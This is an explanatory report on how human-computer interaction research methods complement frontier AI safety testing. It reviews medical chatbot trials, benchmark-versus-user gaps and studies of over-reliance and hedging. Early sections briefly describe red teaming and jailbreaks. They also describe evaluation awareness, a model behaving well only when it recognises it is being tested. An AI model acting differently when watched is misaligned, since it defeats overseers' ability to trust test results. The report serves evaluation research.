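# What human-computer interaction research methods contribute to the safety evaluation of frontier AI models

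## What do HCI researchers study, and what do model safety tests leave out?

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computer systems and how that use affects them. The field grew out of computer science, psychology and design. Much of its research has been on everyday tools such as office software, websites and voice assistants. Researchers have traditionally measured how long people take to complete a task, how many errors they make and how satisfied they are afterwards.

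Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, raise harder questions of the same kind. The harm from a model's bad medical advice depends on whether the patient acts on it, and the harm from a persuasive lie depends on whether anyone believes it. Developers run many safety tests before releasing a frontier model, but most of these tests examine what the model writes, with no user present. HCI methods examine how people respond to what they read.

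### How developers test a model before release

Much of the testing uses automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which a program scores the model without a human user. In a typical safety benchmark, the tasks are harmful requests and the score is the share the model refuses. Developers add harmless requests on sensitive subjects to catch a model that refuses too much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reports tests in seven areas that range from cybersecurity to the model's own welfare. Some of the harmful-request tests consist of a single message, and others run over several turns.

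Red teaming is less fixed. Testers act as attackers and try to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden, by rewording the request, inventing an excuse for it or working up to it slowly. The attackers can be staff, hired specialists, crowd workers or another model. An attack that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreak tests and for jailbreaks that take several turns.

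Free-form text has no answer key, so developers often have a second model, called a judge, score each transcript using a scoring guide. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which a judge rated each transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model had privately treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. Anthropic published the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher. A test is unreliable if the model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why reliable testing before release has become harder.

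Developers publish the results of their safety tests in a system card (or model card), which is released with the model. Each developer's safety framework is a published policy that sets thresholds at which test results would require safeguards or delay a release. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. In a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI determined that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, and it applied its strongest safeguards so far.

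Safety testing happens quickly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the timetable of one outside test for biological misuse. The testers got access on 26 October, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and delivered their final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

### What the tests leave out

One result in Anthropic's September card shows a limit of this kind of testing. Anthropic had a version of the model without safeguards carry out an influence campaign, and the model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the ceiling to tell models apart, and because the campaign's targets were simulated rather than human.

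*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), describes this gap. It applies a principle from safety engineering that inspecting each part of a complex system does not show whether the whole is safe. The paper separates evaluation into three layers, using misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, testers ask whether the model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they ask whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is reading, in what setting, and whether the product labels its output. The systemic impact layer covers effects on public knowledge and trust in shared media, which depend partly on whether a society has fact-checkers and other institutions that people turn to. The same group collected the evaluations that existed at the time and found that 85.6% concerned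 capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact (Google DeepMind, 2023). These figures are now dated, and they don't account for the quality or influence of each evaluation.

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the complaint most fully. The paper first circulated in 2024 and was published in October 2025 in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI and ethics. One of its five authors works at OpenAI. It covers unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, manipulation, and reliance on a model for one's thinking, which it calls interaction harms. These harms build up over repeated use, even if no single reply is objectionable. The paper makes three criticisms of current tests.

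One criticism of model safety tests is that they are static. Most examine one reply to one prompt, so they can miss a harmful pattern of individually harmless replies, as when a companion chatbot agrees with a lonely user every evening for months. They can also miss troubling behaviour that appears only several turns into a conversation. Adding people does not by itself make a test interactive, since a study in which volunteers rate isolated replies is just as static. An automated test can count as interactive if a realistic simulated user (a language model prompted to act as a human user) responds to what the tested model says.

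The tests also treat all users as the same. Researchers or crowd workers write the prompts, and the resulting score is applied to everyone. But real users differ in expertise, age, dialect and state of mind, and models adapt to these differences. A model may refuse a dangerous request from one apparent persona and grant it to another. A model can therefore have a good average score and still work badly for some groups of users.

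The most important criticism of safety tests for HCI is that they have weak construct validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For example, a count of manipulative phrases in a model's replies measures manipulation only if someone has shown that the wording influences people. Similarly, medical exam questions don't establish how well members of the public will do with a model's advice, so researchers have tested this in a randomised trial. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the harm in such cases lies in the effect on the user, so evaluators have to measure that effect.

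The criticism that tests are static applies somewhat less now, and the paper itself acknowledges that practice is changing fast. Anthropic and OpenAI both now run tests over several turns, and OpenAI includes mental health benchmarks with simulated users. However, OpenAI labels those users "adversarial", and part of the paper's complaint was that longer tests focus on hostile use and neglect everyday use. The point about construct validity still seems to hold, because the longer tests still evaluate transcripts.

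Ibrahim and colleagues accept that static tests work for toxic or illegal content, where classifying the text is enough. They also suggest running an experiment with people to establish that a model behaviour has a certain effect, then counting that behaviour automatically in later models. Studies with people would then be used to calibrate benchmarks. These studies would need repeating from time to time, because a link established with one model and one group of users may not hold for the next.

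### Four ways of studying people

In a controlled experiment, the researcher randomly assigns people to different conditions, gives everyone the same task and compares the outcomes. In a hypothetical example, two hundred people answer questions with help from a chatbot whose advice is sometimes wrong, and the researcher tests whether a warning above the advice helps.

- **Random assignment** means that chance decides who gets which condition: a computer's coin toss picks the 100 people who see the warning, so cautious people cannot all end up on one side.
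- **The control group** is the group that provides the comparison, here the 100 people who see the same advice with no warning.
- **Preregistration** means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before collecting data: if the plan was to count wrong answers accepted, the researcher cannot quietly switch to a satisfaction score that came out better.
- **An odds ratio** compares the odds of an event in two groups: if 20 of 100 warned people follow wrong advice (odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25) and 40 of 100 unwarned people do (40 to 60, or about 0.67), the odds ratio is 0.25 / 0.67, or about 0.38.
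- **An effect size in standard deviations** divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores: if trust in the chatbot averages 54 points with the warning and 60 without, and the standard deviation is 20, the effect is 6 / 20 = 0.3 standard deviations.

Odds ratios are easy to misread. In the example, the warning halves the share of people who follow wrong advice, from 40% to 20%, but the odds ratio of 0.38 makes the drop look larger. Effect sizes in standard deviations let readers compare experiments that used different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.3 means that about 62% of the control group trust the chatbot more than the average warned person does.

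An experiment mostly produces a set of numbers for each participant, often accompanied by the conversations. It can establish cause. If participants were randomly assigned to see the warning or not, and the groups differ by more than chance would explain, then the warning caused the difference. The experiment doesn't show whether the same thing would happen with other people, in another product, or after the novelty has worn off.

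Generative models make experiments harder to run because experiments depend on everyone in a condition using the same system, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) review four of their own laboratory studies, on in-car assistants and image generators, and warn that researchers can mistake this randomness for a flaw in the interface. One remedy is to show everyone replies generated in advance. This restores control but removes the live conversation, which may be what a study of persuasion needs to examine. Another remedy is the "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the system, though that person is slow and may not know the subject.

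Ecological validity is the degree to which a study's setting resembles the one its result is applied to. For example, a study in which paid volunteers judge an imaginary child's fever in a browser tab has low ecological validity if its result is applied to parents judging their own child's fever at three in the morning.

In a field study, the researcher gives up experimental control to study people using the system in their ordinary work or life, by observing them, interviewing them or collecting usage logs. Field studies can establish what people use a model for, including uses its developer never planned. They are poor evidence of cause, because people choose whether and how to use the model. For example, if heavy users are lonelier, they may have been lonely before they started using it.

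A field experiment uses random assignment in a real setting, for example by giving the model to a randomly chosen half of a company's staff, so it can support causal claims about use in that setting. The researcher still has little control over training, workload or managers' attitudes toward AI, and Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, include such conditions among the factors that shape the outcome.

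Chat logs from a live product are an enormous source of field data and include rare events that no experiment would capture. However, developers own most of these logs and have privacy and commercial reasons not to share them. The logs also end with the conversation, so researchers have to ask users what they did next.

In a diary study, researchers ask participants to record their use of a model and their experience with it over days or weeks, either at set times or whenever something relevant happens ("I asked it about my rash and decided not to see the doctor"). Each person produces a series of dated entries, usually a mix of ratings and free text. These can establish the order in which things happened and how one person changed, and they capture reasons while they are fresh. Diaries also have the weaknesses of other self-reports. People forget entries, drop out or describe their motives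 as neater than they were, and keeping a diary about a habit can alter the habit. Without a comparison group, a diary study cannot show that the model caused a change.

Unlike the other three, participatory design lets the people involved help decide what the study or the system should be. Researchers hold interviews and workshops with people the system affects, including some who never use it, such as patients whose doctor uses a model to write clinical notes. They collect priorities, objections, scenarios and proposed rules. In fuller versions, participants share the decisions as equals. Ziems and colleagues describe a milder version, used to design GPTCoach, a chatbot that encourages exercise. Its designers first interviewed health experts, who wanted a coach that draws out people's own goals and avoids giving unrequested advice. The designers later hired trained experts to check every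 transcript against that style of coaching, which a benchmark of accurate health advice would not have measured.

This method can show that a test is missing something people care about, but not how common a harm is or what causes it, because a workshop is small and its members speak from their own experience. Building trust with a community also takes time, and developers have little of it in the last weeks before a release.

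Simulated users avoid much of the cost of studies with real people. Researchers can use them to test situations that would be wrong to stage with real people, such as a chatbot mishandling a teenager in crisis, and can steer them through the same conversation repeatedly. Ibrahim and colleagues see promise in them but report that they flatten and misportray marginalised groups, which is a problem if the aim was to stop designing tests around a universal user. Simulated users also have no beliefs or habits for a model to change, so although they can help show what a model does in a long conversation, any claim about its effect on people needs to be checked with real people.

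Researchers must also choose which outcome to measure. Asking people whether they trust a model and observing whether they follow its advice can give different results. The table pairs each safety question with a suitable method and an outcome the researcher can count or score.

| Safety question | Method suited to it | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance: do people follow the model when it is wrong? | Controlled experiment in which the researcher knows which advice is wrong | Share of wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) and of right advice rejected (under-reliance) |
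| Persuasion: can the model change what people believe or do? | Controlled experiment with a control group that gets no persuasive message; field experiment for everyday settings | Shift in belief on a rating scale, or an action such as a donation, straight afterwards and again later |
| Warnings: do people notice, understand and act on them? | Controlled experiment comparing warnings with no warning; field experiment in a live product | Recall of the warning, correct account of its meaning, change in behaviour |
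| Long-term effects: what does regular use do to people? | Diary study or field study over weeks or months, with random assignment where the question is one of cause | Repeated measures of mood, dependence, skill and time spent |
| Uplift: how much better do people do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have? | Controlled experiment with a control group that uses those other tools | Task success, quality of the work, time taken |
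| Choice of what to test: which harms and which users should the tests cover? | Participatory design with the people affected | Harms, scenarios and pass marks that participants put forward, and the changes testers make as a result |

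## Does a model's test score predict how people fare when they use it?

Language models now do very well on medical licensing exams, and millions of people ask them about symptoms. If exam scores predicted how well people do with a model's help, developers could evaluate this use with automated benchmarks alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores predict this in a preregistered randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

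### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, choosing from five levels that ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions each scenario could plausibly indicate. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a terrible headache, which could mean bleeding around the brain (a subarachnoid haemorrhage). The scenarios also included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what to mention.

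Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. The researchers randomly assigned people to get help from GPT-4o (OpenAI), Llama 3 (Meta) or Command R+ (Cohere), or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. Everyone then chose a level of care and listed the medical conditions that informed their choice. A list counted as correct if at least one condition on it matched the doctors' list.

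The chatbots didn't help participants. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times the odds for all chatbot users together, which means roughly 47% of the control group named one if about a third of chatbot users did. The groups did not differ measurably on level of care. About 43% of those answers were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency of the problem. GPT-4o's users were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical questions, so a satisfaction survey would have been misleading.

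### Where the chatbot users lost the right answer

The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions. On its own, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases, but in conversations with participants it named one in 65.7%. Participants then listed one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, whichever model they had used. The rate therefore fell 29 percentage points because GPT-4o didn't mention a relevant condition in the conversation, and about 31 more because participants left it out of their answers.

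| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about. Others asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the model was likely to say.

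The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. In two others, a model based its reply on a single incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". Small differences in wording could also change a model's advice substantially. Two participants with the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one of them said that it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

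Participants had trouble picking out the right condition even when a model mentioned it. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants therefore did little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. When asked to justify their choices, two participants seemed to have treated the model as a person, and one of them remarked on how confident it sounded. Another had apparently held back some symptoms to check the model's suggestions against them.

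Some of the drop between conversation and final answer comes from the scoring, which gives full credit for one match. A conversation that mentions two or three conditions therefore has more chances to earn credit than a final answer that lists one. This rule may also have inflated the models' scores when they worked alone. But it can't explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, because the researchers scored both groups' final answers in the same way. The 30 transcripts illustrate the kinds of mistakes that occurred, but they are too few to show how much each kind contributed.

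### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether two cheaper tests would have revealed the problem. One was MedQA, a widely used benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. They picked out the 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios and compared each model's score on them with its users' results. The exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. The two were also largely uncorrelated, so a developer could not reliably predict users' results by marking down the exam scores. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants scored below 20%.

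Tinnitus had only six exam questions, against 40 each for pneumonia and anaemia, so some of the exam scores are rough. The comparison is also mostly between scenarios rather than models, and three models are too few to show whether a model with a better exam score tends to give its users better results.

In the other test, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with under 34.5% for real participants, and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, compared with under 44.2%. Their results also varied much less than those of real people. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, all ten attempts at choosing a level of care were right or all ten were wrong.

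The researchers used linear regression to see whether simulated patients at least scored higher on the scenarios where people scored higher. The regression coefficient is the number of points by which people's score rises, on average, for each one-point rise in the simulated score. A coefficient of 1 would mean the two rise point for point, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Outcome | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
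|---|---|---|---|
| Right level of care | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Relevant condition named | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Simulated patients' scores weakly predicted how well people chose a level of care and did not predict how well they named conditions. Each coefficient is based on only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide and a modest relationship could still exist. The simulated scores also cluster at 0% and 100%, which flattens the slope even if they rank the scenarios in roughly the right order. But a developer who used these scores to estimate how well real users would do would have overestimated them by at least 13 percentage points on level of care and 26 on conditions.

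### Newer models and real patients

One objection to Bean's trial is its age. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and AI companies have since replaced all three models. Such delays are common in medical research on language models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months before publication, about the age of GPT-4o when Bean's trial appeared.

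How much the model's age matters depends on what limited the users. Given the whole scenario, GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time, so better medical knowledge could add little there. A newer model would have to get more information from users or explain its conclusions better. There was more room to improve on level of care, which GPT-4o alone got right only 64.7% of the time. However, in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement with newer models. The best, o1-mini, reached 74%. That study had no human users, and stronger models have come out since.

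The control group is also out of date. AI summaries in search results were still limited in 2024, so a control group told to use its normal sources today would probably read a lot of AI-written advice.

The other main objection is that participants were acting. They had no pain or fear to motivate them, and they couldn't answer a follow-up question if the scenario didn't cover it. But they had their symptoms written out for them, which real patients don't. It's hard to say which way these differences bias the result.

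A large trial in China could answer part of this question. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025), registered as NCT07250516, compares the Chinese model DeepSeek with ordinary search engines. It enrolled 6,360 people, its full target, and finished in July 2025. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes registry records, each participant reads one of 48 short cases and gives up to three possible diagnoses and a level of urgency. They then answer again after using their assigned tool, so the researchers can measure how much it changed each person's answer. The trial appears to have no published results yet.

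The researchers exclude people in the DeepSeek group who finish in under six minutes, but exclude people in the search group only if they finish in under three. If people who rush tend to do badly, the stricter cut-off would make DeepSeek look better.

The best evidence to the contrary comes from a Google study. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) had 13,917 people describe their own symptoms to a chatbot in the Fitbit app, and randomly assigned them to one of five versions. All five appear to have used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not an especially strong model. In one version, the user led the conversation, as in an ordinary chatbot. The other four were designed to get more information from the user before giving a diagnosis, and their diagnoses were about 28% more accurate on average. A panel of clinicians also judged the chatbot's lists of possible diagnoses more accurate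 than lists that other doctors made from the same transcripts.

This suggests that a model can recover much of the information users leave out if its developer makes it ask questions. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's diagnosis, not what the user concluded or did next, so the study doesn't address the trouble Bean's participants had picking out the right suggestion. It also had no group without a chatbot. Only 1,228 of the participants reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider that could be used to check the chatbot's, and the doctors in the comparison could not ask the patients anything.

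A second randomised study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), has similar limits. Google offered it to 5,960 adults in its health app. People who used a structured assistant before a doctor's appointment more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask than people who used a minimally prompted chatbot, and clinicians rated the assistant's conversations as more comprehensive. The participants' ratings are hard to interpret, because GPT-4o's users in Bean's trial also thought well of language models.

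*Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment, gave real patients access to a chatbot, and only 17% of them used it. The chatbot changed what those patients asked their doctors for, which led to fewer prescriptions and more tests. A chatbot's advice can therefore affect real medical decisions, even though Bean's trial found no significant effect on people's choice of care. *Directional AI Advice* attributes the direction of these changes to the caution developers train into models, but it does not establish whether the patients were better off.

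In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, researchers assigned people either Microsoft Copilot or Google search to answer questions about using the Australian health system. The Copilot group did better on two of the eight tasks, with no clear difference on the other six.

### How much depends on the wording

The format of a test's questions could also create a gap between test scores and users' results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* set off an argument about this in 2026. Its main finding was that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies when asked to triage, or decide how urgently someone needs care. The questions were exam-style, and the product had to answer with one of four letters and could not ask the patient anything.

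In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran the test's 60 written cases on six frontier models. They found that the 51.6% was based on just four cases, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. With the exact exam wording, the six models underestimated urgency in 16.7% of answers to those four cases. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models reply in prose, but was 20.8% when they kept the patient's words and required a single-letter answer.

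Most of that difference seems to come from converting prose answers to a four-point scale. Every prose answer that counted as a failure had recommended care the same day, and many told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The scorers had to score these answers as "within 24–48 hours".

Across all 60 cases, scores were slightly lower with patient-style wording and prose answers (78.7%) than with the exam format (81.8%). An earlier version of the paper, based on 17 different cases, found that scores were 6.4 points higher with patient-style messages and claimed that natural interaction "rescues" triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that this claim does not hold in general.

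The rewritten messages kept every fact in the original cases, and the models scored only about three points lower on them. In Bean's trial, where real people decided what to type, GPT-4o's rate of naming a relevant condition fell by 29 points. The models and outcomes differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that missing facts hurt performance more than informal language does. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test had no human users and stopped after the model's first reply. About 60% of the prose replies gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and the test could not show whether a patient would do so.

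*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the start of the conversation. It uses "preformulation gap" to mean the distance between a vague, minimised or misleading complaint and a problem stated clearly enough for a clinician to act on. Most medical benchmarks begin after someone has closed that gap. In one of the paper's four cases, the patient first blames vomiting on food poisoning, and it comes out only later that the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin dose.

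Hua and colleagues ran the cases in July 2026 on three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A patient who felt reassured might stop reading there. A short instruction to ask questions first reduced this to 0 of 12. The instruction was less effective at getting the models to ask the right questions, since only one of the three then asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply.

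So at least some 2026 models still have a tendency that could produce the failures in Bean's trial, and developers can partly correct it with a few lines of text. The study was a small demonstration that ran each case once, and the researchers wrote the cases to expose the problem. Because the patients were scripts or another language model, the study cannot show how often real people would be misled.

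### The same comparison outside medicine

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) made a similar comparison with maths, physics and moral reasoning. They took 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that developers have long used to report general knowledge and reasoning. Online workers got the questions one at a time and had to chat with GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, before answering. They could phrase their messages however they liked and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The researchers also tested the workers and each model alone.

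Across questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy when it answered alone and its users' accuracy was about 0.45, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means that one score perfectly predicts the other and 0 means no linear relationship. Some of the shortfall is noise, because a limited number of people answered each question, but Chang and colleagues calculated that noise alone would have left the correlation between 0.88 and 0.94. The benchmark did help predict how users would do, but far less than it would if chatting with a person were equivalent to taking the test.

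How the researchers tested the models without users also made a large difference here. When a model had to answer with a single letter, the usual benchmark format, its accuracy differed from its users' by 21 points on average. Letting it answer in its own words, which developers could do without recruiting anyone, cut this gap to 10 points.

Only 34% of the conversations resembled the benchmark, with the user passing on the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues examined questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that users got wrong with its help. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations. In the rest, it had given a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked a related but different question or left out something essential. Users ignoring correct answers was the smaller problem, whereas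 in Bean's trial both problems were large. One likely reason is that a maths question has one answer to copy, while a conversation about symptoms leaves the user with several possibilities.

The overall effect of AI was also much better than in Bean's trial. Some workers answered each question alone before using the chatbot. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Users of the weaker model sometimes noticed its mistakes, and they were more accurate than the model alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. Chang and colleagues also had some success training a simulated user on these conversations.

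The most useful result for someone choosing between models is that GPT-4o's lead over Llama-3.1-8b was much smaller when people used them. On the benchmark, with each model working alone, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate. With users, its lead was 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 points when they tried the question themselves first.

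## How is over-reliance measured, and what reduces it?

Over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice) depend on the person as much as on the model. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong. One user accepts every answer and ends up with 10 mistakes. Another corrects 8 of the 10 errors but also replaces 15 of the model's right answers with wrong ones, and ends up with 17 mistakes. The model's error rate is 10% in both cases, so evaluators can't tell from it that the first user over-relies on the model and the second mostly under-relies on it. A developer could also change how much people rely on a model without changing its answers, for example by making its replies sound more confident.

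Reliance in this sense concerns particular decisions. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a separate matter that takes weeks or months to study.

### Answer, advice, answer

Researchers can tell reliance from coincidental agreement only if they know what a person would have answered without the model. The standard design comes from psychological research on human advisers. A participant answers a question, sees the model's advice and then answers again. The researchers know the right answer and control which advice is wrong. They often make half of it wrong so that they have enough cases of both good and bad advice.

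When the answer is a number, they can calculate the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured weight of advice using photographs of jars, one of which held 856 jellybeans. If someone guesses 600, sees the model's estimate of 900 and changes the guess to 700, the weight of advice is 100 / 300, or about 0.33. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure is undefined if the advice matches the first guess, and it doesn't show whether the person was wise to change their guess. A model estimate of 700 would be well short of 856, but it would still help someone who guessed 600.

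For questions with right and wrong answers, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates. They ignore cases where the person's first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whom the person was relying on. The remaining cases give:

Share of own errors corrected = wrong first answers changed to right after good advice / all wrong first answers that met good advice

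Share of own correct answers kept = right first answers kept despite bad advice / all right first answers that met bad advice

The paper calls these rates relative AI reliance, where a low value means under-reliance, and relative self-reliance, where a low value means over-reliance.

In an invented example, a person answers 100 questions. On 40 of them she is wrong at first and the model is right, and she corrects 30. On another 20 she is right at first and the model is wrong, and she keeps 8 of her answers. Her rates are 30 / 40 = 0.75 and 8 / 20 = 0.40, so she gives up a right answer more often than not when the model's advice is wrong. On the last 40 questions she and the model agree from the start, and she changes nothing. The table compares her with a second person who does much better on the same questions.

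| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Own errors corrected | 30 of 40 (0.75) | 40 of 40 (1.00) |
| Own correct answers kept | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 18 of 20 (0.90) |
| Final answers that match the model's | 82 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Right final answers where person and model first disagreed | 38 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

Suppose two people each agree with a model 82% of the time, but one can tell good advice from bad and the other mostly can't. A researcher who recorded only overall agreement would conclude that they rely on the model equally.

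Researchers haven't settled on these rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures, found little research on whether they are valid across fields. Competing schemes also label the same event differently. If the person and the model are both wrong at first and the person ends up right, one scheme counts this as appropriate reliance, another as "beneficial under-reliance", and Schemmer's rates leave it out. Two-option questions also don't let people answer "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less willing to give that answer once they have advice, even if the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

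In some experiments, researchers don't ask participants for an answer before showing them the model's advice, because the questions are too hard for most people to attempt alone. They instead randomly assign participants to conditions and compare how often each group agrees with right and wrong advice. This can show that a change to the model's replies altered reliance, but the agreement rate includes people who would have given the same answer without the advice.

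### Hedged answers

One way to try to reduce over-reliance is to have the model express uncertainty. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people in the US, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. It never hedged for one of these groups. For the other two, it hedged on half the questions, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

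People who saw the AI's answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right, compared with 72.8% for those who saw first-person hedges and 67.9% for those who saw impersonal ones. Only the first-person improvement was statistically significant. The group without AI did best, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising given how bad the AI's advice was. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the group without AI. First-person hedges reduced this over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

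Hedging also made people less accurate when the system was right. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the system was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the system was right. In the impersonal group, the corresponding changes were from 32.8% to 48.0% and from 94.8% to 83.1%. Both kinds of hedge improve overall accuracy if half the answers are wrong. But if the same effects held for a better model, random first-person hedges would reduce overall accuracy once the model was right more than about 74% of the time, and impersonal ones would do so above about 57%. These thresholds are rough because the estimates behind them are uncertain. Still, most current models are far more accurate than that on questions of this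 kind, so hedges would help overall only if they appeared more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

The wording an answer uses to express confidence strongly affects how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's", 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and never when it began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's".

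In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when a model's hedges match its confidence. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its answer. They then showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with the models' explanations, but not the probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

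The researchers scored the models' confidence ratings, and those of people reading the models' explanations, by how often a randomly chosen right answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.75 to 0.78, and the people scored 0.59 to 0.60. So the models had fairly useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations didn't convey most of it. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

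In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the explanations sounded. They then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, to simulate a model that hedges when it should. Participants were better at judging which of these answers to believe, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, and when they departed from the model's answer they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Hedging can lead someone to doubt a wrong answer, but they still have to find the right one. In Kim's experiment people could search the web, which may be why hedging helped them more.

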